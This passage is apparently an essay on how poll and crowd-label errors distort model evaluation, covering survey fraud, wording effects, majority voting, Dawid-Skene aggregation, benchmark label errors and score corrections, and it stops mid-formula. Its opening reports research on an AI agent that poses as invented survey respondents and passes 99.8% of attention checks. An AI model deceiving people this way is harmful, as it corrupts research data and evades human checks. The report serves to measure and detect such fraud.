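Bogus survey responses can now come from AI as well as from people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys in the character of an invented person and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

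This shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that an agent on a well-run panel would also need to have a believable account history and avoid detection over many surveys.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms to measure how common AI agents are (*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*). Their checks flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer on every other platform. Most of the flagged answers looked more like those of scripted bots than those of language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers were several times larger than the effect of AI.

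Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the survey company Prolific paid for the study, employs two of its authors and supplied the detection tool. In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool because Prolific hasn't released it. The study's participants also had high approval ratings, so its figures may be too low for less selective surveys. Mercer classed 1% of answers to an open-ended question in Pew's 2024 data as probably AI-written, but this covers only the answers that were easy to spot.

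AI-generated answers in a poll would raise a model's score if they resembled the model's own answers. If a share *c* of the respondents are copies of the model under test, the Wasserstein distance between the model and the poll shrinks by that share. With *c* at 16%, a model that should score 0.80 would score 0.83. At the 1% that Gordon and colleagues found on most platforms, the gain would be 0.002. Paid annotators who use chatbots create a similar problem for crowd labels.

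### Wording and order

In a split-ballot experiment, a pollster asks two random halves of a sample different versions of a question. Donald Rugg reported a classic example in *Experiments in Wording Questions: II* (1941). When asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 62% of Americans said it should not. When asked whether it should forbid them, only 46% said it should, although the two answers mean the same thing.

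Among people with an opinion, the figures are 75% and 54%. A model that consistently assigned 75% to restricting the speeches would score 1 against the first version and 0.79 against the second.

The order of the answers matters too. Mercer describes a question on whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the country legally. The share choosing "should not be allowed to stay" was 43% when that answer came first and 34% when it came second. Across 13 questions, putting an answer first raised its share by an average of 7 points, though this was an opt-in survey and careless respondents caused much of the effect. Pollsters can randomly assign half the respondents to each order and combine the results, but they can't average over every possible wording.

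Giving a model the same wording as the public may not cancel out these effects. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this with nine models, using Pew questions rewritten in ways known to shift people's answers in a particular direction. No model followed the human pattern on all five kinds of change. All nine also changed their answers in response to typing errors, which don't affect people's answers. The models, from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, are now old. If newer models behave similarly, part of the difference between a model's answers and a poll's results comes from differences in how models and people respond to a questionnaire.

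### Opinions people did not have before

Question wording can affect answers most when respondents don't have a settled view. Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), compared the answers the same Americans gave to political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. We would expect this result if six in 20 had a fixed opinion and the other 14 tossed a coin each time.

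On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, people's answers four years apart matched about as well as their answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have matched less well after four years. Converse concluded that a minority had real opinions on the issue and the rest answered more or less at random.

Christopher Achen disputed this in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), arguing that vague questions caused much of the instability. After he corrected for measurement error, the same people's opinions looked far more stable. The difference matters to an evaluator because better questions would fix the problem Achen describes but could not supply opinions that people don't have.

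Some people will give an opinion on a law that doesn't exist. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act, a law they had made up. About a third took a side, but far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion on the matter. If a benchmark included such a question, a model that picked a side would do better than one that replied that there was no such law, because that reply couldn't be scored as an answer.

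John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered an explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that most people have many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever ones come to mind at that moment. Someone might think of a cousin on welfare one month and a tax bill the next, and give opposite answers about welfare spending without having changed their mind. "Forbid" can also bring different considerations to mind from "not allow". If this is right, on many issues people have no single hidden opinion for a pollster to uncover. The published split shows how people react to a particular question, and they might react differently after the information and discussion that a deliberative poll provides.

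### Asking the same people twice

Evaluators who want a model to predict individual answers need to know how consistently those people answer the same question. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, some of which the researchers asked again in a later wave. Answers to the repeated questions had an average consistency of 0.82, where 1 means identical answers.

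A model can match people's poll answers more often than people match their own answers when asked again. Suppose everyone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. Two interviews with the same person will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always predicts each person's usual answer will be right 90% of the time, because only the person's answer varies.

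Individuals' inconsistent answers distort a poll's overall percentages less. If as many people switch from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes", the totals stay the same. Stable totals are therefore weak evidence of stable opinions, since a large group of people answering by coin toss would also split about 50/50 every time.

Some researchers use a set of recorded answers as the ground truth. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) treat everyone in the Twin-2K-500 dataset as the full population, draw smaller samples from it and test how well their method recovers the full result. This is reasonable for comparing survey designs because the target is known exactly, but it counts an answer as true even if the person would have changed it a week later.

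### Polls that have gone out of date

An accurate poll can be out of date by the time an evaluator uses it. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* cites a large random-sample survey in which the share of British adults who identify as Christian fell from 54% in early 2018 to 44% in summer 2025. If an evaluator uses the 2018 figure as the reference, a model that gives the 2025 share scores 0.90 and a model that gives the 2018 share scores 1, so a developer who selected models by this score would choose the outdated one.

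The Pew polls in OpinionQA date from 2017 to 2021. One question that Tjuatja and colleagues took from it asks whether the country is "now" more united than before the coronavirus outbreak. Respondents answered during the pandemic, but a current model may reasonably take "now" to mean the present.

One solution is to match the dates. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used records of models' almost daily predictions of voters' opinions of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump during the 2024 campaign. It compared these predictions with five polls of 1,023 to 2,496 people, using each poll's interview dates. The median model put Harris's favourability at about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the average of the polls. This gap is well outside the sampling error, and out-of-date polls can't explain it. Two of the polls covered the same five days in August, so the researchers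 could also check whether a model agreed with one pollster and not the other.

When no recent poll exists, an evaluator can give the date of an older poll in the prompt and ask what people thought then. The older poll is a suitable standard for testing the model's knowledge of past opinion.

### How pollsters respond

Pollsters have methods for reducing several of these errors. Weighting, for example, can make up for a shortage of people without a degree if those who respond resemble those who don't. But Enns and Marshall point out that if mainly the members of that group who are interested in politics respond, giving them more weight makes the whole public look more interested than it is. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) adds that standard weighting methods assume accurate answers, so they don't correct for respondents who lie, for example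 by claiming to have visited space.

Fraud checks remove some of those people. Mercer applied three checks to the same 2024 survey. Trap questions removed anyone who claimed to have done something practically impossible. A commercial screening service looked for careless answers and suspicious devices. The third check kept only people whose names and addresses matched a voter register.

| | No check | Trap questions | Screening service | Voter register |
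|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Answered "yes" to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average advantage of being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Checking respondents against the voter register made the data worse because it removed many honest people who didn't want to give their address and kept some bogus respondents who supplied matching details. Even the useful checks could make a particular figure less accurate. Before any checks, Harris and Trump were tied at 48% each, close to the actual result. Harris led by 3 points with trap questions and by 6 with the screening service. Her supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, and bogus respondents had offset this because they tended to claim that they had voted for the winner.

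Pew Research Center's main defence is to control who can join its panel. In its *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's head of methods, calculates that someone with five AI accounts could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys. A Pew panelist has one account and would earn about $22. Kennedy accepts that a panelist could still paste a question into a chatbot, but there is little money in doing so on a large scale.

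An evaluator who collects polls automatically also needs to check that they took place. Campaigns & Elections' *Fake Surveys and Big Misses* reports that a firm called Median Strategies admitted in August 2026 to inventing surveys in Wisconsin and Los Angeles, which some poll trackers had failed to vet.

Good polls also have a record of accuracy. On each of the three probability-based panels in Pew's 2021 comparison, about half of the 28 measures had an average error below 2 percentage points. The largest error was on turnout in the 2020 election, which all three overestimated by 8 or 9 points. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, argues that missed election forecasts are a poor reason to distrust polls on issues, because a forecaster must also guess who will vote, and people are bad at predicting their own behaviour.

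This record is good evidence that a panel reaches roughly the right people and that most of them answer factual questions honestly. It is weaker evidence about opinions, which can't be checked against government records. A panel could get the national smoking rate exactly right and still give different results depending on whether a question says "forbid" or "not allow".

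## Turning crowd votes into an answer key, and what its errors do to a score

A pollster reports how many people gave each answer, but an evaluator building an answer key wants one label per item. The evaluator usually gets it by asking several crowd annotators and keeping the most common label. This is most likely to work when every item has one correct answer. Many tasks don't meet this condition, because annotators can have good reasons to disagree. Even when a task does meet it, the most common label can be wrong.

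### The accuracy of a majority vote

Suppose three annotators each label a yes-or-no item correctly 70% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. There are three ways for exactly two of them to be right, each with a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, which adds 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. For any odd number *n* of annotators with accuracy *p*, the majority's accuracy is

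$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With five annotators this gives 84%, and with 11 it gives 92%. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. If voters make independent errors and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the accuracy of the majority vote rises toward 100% as more voters are added.

By the same arithmetic, adding annotators makes the majority vote less accurate when an item is misleading. If each annotator has only a 40% chance of getting it right, the majority of three is right 35% of the time and the majority of five is right 32% of the time.

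Independence means that knowing whether one annotator was right doesn't help you predict whether another was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they saw the same evidence or learned the same misconception. The last column of the table shows how shared mistakes affect an answer key. There, the annotators are right 80% of the time on three quarters of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, so their average accuracy is still 70%.

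| Votes per item | 70% accurate on every item | 40% accurate on every item | 80% accurate on most items, 40% on a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 76% |

An evaluator who measured the annotators' average accuracy and applied Condorcet's theorem would expect the majority of 11 votes to be correct on 92% of items, but it would be correct on only 80%. Paying for 101 votes would make the answer key less accurate, because the majority is already likely to be wrong on the misleading items and the extra votes would make it almost certain to be wrong.

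Condorcet's two conditions conflict in cases like this. Across all the items, annotators are right more than half the time, but their errors aren't independent, since one person's mistake is a sign that the item is misleading. Their errors are independent within each type of item, but they are usually wrong on the misleading type. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, slightly misleading items must be no more common than slightly easy ones. For example, items that annotators get right 40% of the time must be no more common than items they get right 60% of the time. The annotators in the last column fail this condition, so the accuracy of their majority vote falls after 11 votes.

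The vote count alone doesn't show which items are misleading. A four-to-one vote could come from an easy item with one careless annotator or from a misleading item that only one person understood. Under some voting rules, annotators also predict how others will vote, which is meant to help identify items where the minority is correct.

### Weighting annotators without knowing the answers

Majority voting gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. Weighting them by accuracy would be better, but measuring accuracy seems to require the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate both together. They designed it for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true response may be unavailable. The algorithm has four steps:

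1. Start with the vote shares. If two annotators out of three say "yes", treat the item as 67% likely to be a "yes".
2. Treat these probabilities as correct and estimate each annotator's error rates, meaning how often they say "no" when the answer is "yes" and the reverse. Estimate how common each answer is too.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

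In step 3, the probability that answer *k* is correct is proportional to

$$\pi_k \prod_{m} \theta_m(z_m \mid k)$$

where π is how common the answer is and θ is the chance that annotator *m* would give the label *z* if *k* were correct. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, Ana is 90% accurate, and Ben and Carl are 60% accurate. Ana says "yes" and the other two say "no". Ana's vote multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each of the other votes multiplies them by 0.4/0.6. The result is 4 to 1, so the algorithm answers "yes" with 80% confidence against the majority. Over many items, following Ana gives a key that is 90% accurate, compared with 79% for majority voting.

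The algorithm can discover that Ana is the best annotator because of who agrees with whom. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and equally likely on "yes" and "no" items, their rate of agreement *g* satisfies

$$2g_{AB} - 1 = (2p_A - 1)(2p_B - 1)$$

Ana agrees with Ben on 58% of the items and with Carl on 58%, but Ben and Carl agree on 52%. For these three agreement rates *g*, 2*g* − 1 is 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying Ana's two values and dividing by the third gives (2*p* − 1)² = 0.64, so Ana's accuracy *p* is 90%. It could also be 10%, because the square root can be negative. As *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out, swapping the two answers throughout would fit the votes equally well, so the evaluator has to assume, for at least one annotator, that their labels are right more often than wrong.

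Now suppose Ben and Carl both paste every item into the same chatbot, which is 60% accurate. Each is as accurate as before and still agrees with Ana 58% of the time, but they now agree with each other on every item. The same calculation estimates Ben and Carl's accuracy at 100% and Ana's at 58%. The algorithm copies the chatbot's answers into the key with complete confidence, and the key's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%. If Ben and Carl shared answers on only half the items, the algorithm would still estimate their accuracy at 86% and Ana's at 61%. It infers accuracy from agreement, which is valid only when people have no other reason to agree.

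Adding annotators doesn't necessarily remove errors from the answer key. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that a method which assumes annotators err independently can keep getting a fixed share of labels wrong however many annotators it has, even if each does better than chance. They also construct a case with three annotators in which such a method is given each one's exact accuracy and still picks the wrong label with near-certainty. The paper is mainly about language models used as judges, which often make the same mistakes because they share training data.

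*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting in simulations of twelve annotators. With five expert and seven mediocre annotators, Dawid and Skene's method beat majority voting by 3 to 3.5 percentage points. Its advantage was 8.7 to 10.8 points in a separate run where two of the twelve annotators were wrong more often than right and everyone's error rates depended on the correct answer.

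Votes from real crowds can be hard to turn into an accurate answer key. For *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 415 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk sort 3,177 fragments of biomedical abstracts into five categories, such as "method" and "finding". They collected 20 votes per fragment with each of two interfaces and checked the results against a biomedical expert's labels. The majority vote was right on 48% of the fragments with one interface and 44% with the other. Dawid and Skene's method reached about 55% with both. The best crowd result, 81.5%, came from removing workers who did badly on quality checks and then applying a simpler version of the method that gives each worker a single accuracy. GPT-4 alone reached 83.6%.

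That 81.5% is hard to reproduce without the expert's labels. He and colleagues tried eight methods on the same remaining votes. The resulting keys had accuracies from 47% to 81.5%, and the researchers could tell which method to use only by comparing the keys with the expert's labels.

A model that wrongly assumes independence may still be better than treating an imperfect answer key as the truth. Medical researchers use similar models to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. In a simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but that they were still much better than those obtained by treating one imperfect test as the truth.

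Evaluators can find some shared mistakes without knowing any correct answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave language models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one mistake. The same check would work on annotators, but it misses consistent errors. Annotators who think that falling inflation means falling prices will all accept "prices came down" and reject "prices went up".

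### What a faulty key does to a score

On a yes-or-no item, a model's answer matches the key when both are right or both are wrong. If the model's true accuracy is *a*, the key's accuracy is *b* and their errors are independent, the model's measured accuracy is

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

With a key that is 90% accurate, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that is 95% accurate scores 86%, including half a point for items on which it makes the same mistake as the key. The formula also equals (1 − *b*) + (2*b* − 1)*a*, so this key shrinks every gap between models by a fifth. The better model still comes first, but an evaluator needs more items to be sure. With more than two possible answers, the model and the key often disagree even when both are wrong, so a model gains less from the key's mistakes.

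A faulty key also distorts measured calibration. A model that is 95% confident in each answer and right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Scored against this key, it would appear to be right only 86% of the time, and therefore overconfident. A developer who corrected this apparent overconfidence would make the model's stated confidence less accurate.

Shared errors can change the ranking. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 items out of 100, and so is a model with 90% accuracy. If they are wrong on 10 completely different items, they disagree on 20 and the model scores 80%. Each mistake they share raises the score by two points:

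| Mistakes shared with the key, out of 10 | Measured accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected if errors are independent) | 82% | Below a 95% model |
| 3 | 86% | Level with a 95% model |
| 5 | 90% | Level with a perfect model |
| 10 | 100% | Above both |

The comparisons assume that the 95% model's errors are independent of the key's. A perfect model never matches the key's wrong answers, so it always scores 90%.

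Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that shows how much correlation this takes. If two judges have error rates *e* and *k*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they make the same mistake at a rate of

$$ek + \rho\sqrt{e(1-e)\,k(1-k)}$$

For the 90% model and the 90% key to share three mistakes in 100 items, ρ must be about 0.22. When Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of language models on false claims, the correlation between the errors in their text answers averaged 0.25. If one language model supplied the key for testing another, a correlation of that size would be enough for a 90% model to score as high as a 95% one. The same figure may not apply to a key written by people, but the calculation shows that the overlap needn't be large to have this effect.

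On yes-or-no items, a model can score higher than the key's accuracy only if more than half of the model's wrong answers match the key. An evaluator who believes a key is 90% accurate should therefore be suspicious of a 94% score. The evaluator may have underestimated the key's accuracy, or the model may have learned the key's mistakes.

### Errors in published benchmarks

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the most influential audit of label errors, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A trained model flagged items where its prediction strongly contradicted the label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the largest datasets, and the study counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed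 about half of the flagged errors. The study estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, averaged over the ten test sets. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10% for QuickDraw (sketches), and was 6% for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

This method finds only errors that the model flags. When experts checked a sample of ImageNet pictures that the model had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimate for the whole test set to nearly 20%. In most of the unflagged pictures with problems, the label was one of two that fitted. These made up 9.1% of the unflagged pictures, while the experts chose a different label outright for only 3.2%.

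Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. The paper's well-known reversal occurred only among the mislabelled pictures. On those pictures, NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some reversal is inevitable in this subset, because a model that repeats the wrong label can't also give the right one. But the larger models repeated the wrong labels more often, which suggests that they had learned the dataset's typical mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50, a larger relative, if the share of mislabelled pictures rose from about 3% to 9%. These models are now of historical interest, but the table above shows the same mechanism.

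In a more recent audit, correction did change the overall ranking. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) took 160 items from each of four datasets that test whether a text is consistent with its source. In one item, the source says that Hillary Clinton was the Democratic nominee in 2016, and the text "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labelled inconsistent with it. Four language models relabelled every item. Where their combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either label. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels, depending on the dataset.

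| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 83% | 3rd to 1st |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned for inference first | 87% | 87% | 1st to 2nd |
| DeBERTa | 76% | 73% | 2nd to 8th |

The ranks cover nine models and use a different measure, the area under the ROC curve, which is higher when a model tends to score consistent texts above inconsistent ones. Both DeBERTa models are small language models that Nahum and colleagues had fine-tuned on other items from the same datasets. The measured-accuracy formula helps explain why they fell relative to the other models. About 13 labels in 100 were wrong, and the accuracies in the table imply that the plain DeBERTa model repeated about eight of those 13 mistakes, the other DeBERTa model six or seven, and GPT-4 one or two. The fine-tuned models had probably learned to make the datasets'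 mistakes, which the original key counted as correct.

The corrected scores may still be too high for the language models. Nahum and colleagues rechecked only the items where the four models disagreed with the original label, and GPT-4 was one of the four. If the models agreed with a wrong label, the item wasn't rechecked and GPT-4 still gets credit for it. The 83% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. This problem affects the large fall in DeBERTa's score less, because that fall depends on items the experts did check.

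When the models disagreed with a label and were more than 95% confident, the label was wrong more than two thirds of the time. An evaluator with a limited budget can find many errors by reviewing those items first, but their error rate is a poor guide to the rate in the rest of the dataset.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Paid annotators have a reason to use chatbots, since they earn more by working faster. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise scientific abstracts. They used keystroke data and a classifier that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

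More recent figures vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, with about 50 people in each group. They flagged respondents who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8% on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues also found Mechanical Turk to be by far the worst platform, but they looked for AI agents and flagged far fewer of its respondents.

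The 84% is uncertain, because Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce chatbot use, but 29% of the responses then contained useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

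All of these figures come from writing tasks. Someone who only has to click "yes" or "no" saves less time by asking a chatbot, so the rate may be lower for labelling. It is also harder to measure, because a click contains no pasted text. Even with written answers, researchers often have to guess whether AI was used. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowds, and 44 had noticed answers written by AI. Six of those 44 said they had included such answers in their data without any special treatment.

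The main danger in an answer key is correlated errors. Suppose five annotators are each 70% accurate on their own, but some secretly use the same chatbot, which is 80% accurate. The evaluator then tests that chatbot and a better model, which is 95% accurate and makes independent errors.

| Annotators using the chatbot | Accuracy of the key | Chatbot's score | Better model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
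| 0 of 5 | 84% | 70% | 80% |
| 1 of 5 | 86% | 80% | 83% |
| 2 of 5 | 85% | 91% | 81% |
| 3 of 5 | 80% | 100% | 77% |

When two annotators use the chatbot, the key is slightly more accurate than one made without it, so checking the key's accuracy wouldn't reveal a problem. But the chatbot now scores ten points higher than a much better model. To detect this problem, an evaluator has to find out whether the annotators' mistakes resemble those of a model under test.

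Removing unreliable annotators also raises the cost. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, paid 41 crowdworkers and discarded the work of 23. This raised the price of 100 usable examples from a nominal $41 to $93, more than the $69 that local students would have cost.

Some evaluators openly replace the annotators with a language model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether this is justified, using 50 to 100 items that at least three people have labelled. The test removes each person in turn and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it wins this comparison against at least half of the people. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets tested. Passing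 shows that a model can stand in for a typical member of the group, but a model that shares a misconception held by the whole group is more likely to pass.

### Correcting a score with a small expert sample

An evaluator who can afford expert labels for a few hundred items can use them to correct a score based on thousands of crowd labels. The simplest correction uses the experts to estimate the key's accuracy *b* and then solves the measured-accuracy formula for the model's true accuracy:

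$$a = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - (1-b)}{2b-1}$$

Correcting for a key that is 90% accurate raises a score of 86% to 95%. This is right if the model's errors are independent of the key's. If a model makes exactly the same mistakes as the key, its corrected accuracy is 112.5%, which is impossible, so the error is easy to notice. But a 90% accurate model that shares three mistakes per 100 questions with the key also scores 86%, and the formula would raise it to 95%, which is wrong but plausible.

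A similar correction works for estimating how common something is. Suppose experts find that annotators call 90% of harmful chatbot replies harmful, but also 20% of harmless ones. If the annotators call 34% of all replies harmful, the true share is (34 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 20%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* shows that, unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this correction doesn't require annotators' errors to be independent. The correction can fail if the error rates depend on the kind of item. For instance, if one model writes more politely than another, annotators may miss more of its harmful replies, and using the same correction for both models would favour the polite one.

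Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids these assumptions about errors. Instead of estimating the key's accuracy, the evaluator measures how much the key changes this particular model's score:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{crowd score on all items} + (\text{expert score} - \text{crowd score on the expert sample})$$

Suppose a model matches the crowd's key on 68% of 10,000 yes-or-no items, and experts label a random 400 of them. The experts disagree with the crowd on 20 items. The model's answers match the experts' labels on 14 of these and the crowd's on six, so its score on the sample is eight items, or two percentage points, higher with the experts' labels. Adding those two points to 68% gives an estimated accuracy of 70%. The margin of error is about ±2.4 points, compared with about ±4.5 for the 400 expert labels alone. Without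 the crowd's labels, the evaluator would need about 1,400 expert labels to get a margin of ±2.4 points.

The method also corrects for mistakes that a model shares with the crowd. In a typical sample of 400 items, the 90% model that repeats every error in a 90% key matches the crowd but not the experts on 40, so the correction lowers its score by 10 points, from 100% to 90%. The 95% model's score rises from 86% to about 95%, which restores the correct ranking.

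Crowd labels don't always improve the estimate. For the 95% model in that example, the margin of error is ±3.0 points with the correction and ±2.1 with the 400 expert labels alone. This is because the expert score of a model that is nearly always right varies little from sample to sample, while the difference between a poor key and the experts varies a lot. As a rough rule for yes-or-no items, crowd labels help if the key's error rate is below *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy. That limit is 21% for a 70% model but less than 5% for a 95% model. A later version of the method gives the crowd labels less weight when they are less useful.

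The experts must label a random sample of the same items, or a sample where the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection. They can't label only the items a model has flagged as suspicious, because those contain far more errors than the rest. The sample must also be new to the developer, since a model tuned on those 400 items would do better on them than on the other 9,600.

Correcting crowd labels with expert labels replaces the crowd's errors with the experts' own. In the ImageNet audit, the expert reviewers initially agreed on 77% of the pictures, and the two researchers who rechecked labels for Nahum and colleagues agreed on 76% of theirs. Both groups settled most of their disagreements by discussion, but a label they agreed on could still be wrong.

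## Scoring against the majority when annotators have reason to disagree

The corrections in the last section assume that each item has one right answer, which careful experts could supply. On many language tasks, careful people read the same words and reach different answers. A model scored against the majority is marked wrong even if it gives the answer 40% of people would give.

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI). In this task, annotators read a sentence, treat it as true, and decide whether a second sentence is definitely true, definitely false or neither. Ordinary sentences leave many details unstated, so annotators can have good reason to disagree.

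### Disagreement that more labels don't remove

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, 2019) tested whether disagreement in natural language inference (NLI) is just noise. They took 500 sentence pairs from five NLI datasets and showed each pair to 50 Mechanical Turk workers, who used a slider to mark how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. After removing workers who rated too few pairs or whose ratings agreed unusually little with other workers', they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

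If workers differed only through random error, their ratings would form a single cluster around one answer. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one statistical model with a single cluster and another that allowed several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one cluster, but 20% had a second with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, the one with extra clusters usually predicted the held-back ratings better. In one such pair, workers disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

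Missing context could explain the disagreement, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski ran another experiment in which workers saw two single words, two sentences, or a whole paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose as context was added, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For instance, workers generally agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, most leaned towards ruling picnicking out, while a smaller group stayed neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the experiment exploratory, and fatigue from reading longer texts could account for some of the extra variance. Still, the experiment suggests that evaluators can't count on context to produce agreement.

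The largest collection of votes on natural language inference is ChaosNLI, from Nie, Zhou and Bansal's *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020). It has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. About two thirds of the items come from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and Nie and colleagues chose these items because only three of the five original annotators had agreed on the label. Researchers still use ChaosNLI; for example, *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares language models' probabilities with its human votes.

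Some of these items remained almost evenly divided among 100 people. When asked whether an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom is sewing, 35 answered "definitely true", 34 "definitely false" and 31 "neither". On other items, the disagreement disappeared. All 100 people agreed that if a man running a marathon talks to his friend, there is a man running, although two of the first five annotators had not chosen the majority label. Five labels are too few to distinguish a careless annotator from a real difference of opinion.

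The annotators are also too few to produce a stable answer key. If a population splits 60/40 on an item, the majority of five annotators will give the more popular answer only 68% of the time, and two evaluators who each hire five annotators will get different labels 43% of the time. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared their own majority labels with the published ones, the labels matched on 65% to 79% of items, depending on the dataset. Some of the mismatch comes from converting slider positions into categories.

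### Why a perfect predictor of votes looks badly calibrated

Lasting disagreement causes particular trouble for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Evaluators usually measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE):

1. Group the items by the model's confidence in its top answer, for example 50–60%, 60–70% and so on.
2. In each group, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that match the key.
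3. Average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more items.

In symbols, with *N* items in groups *B*,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

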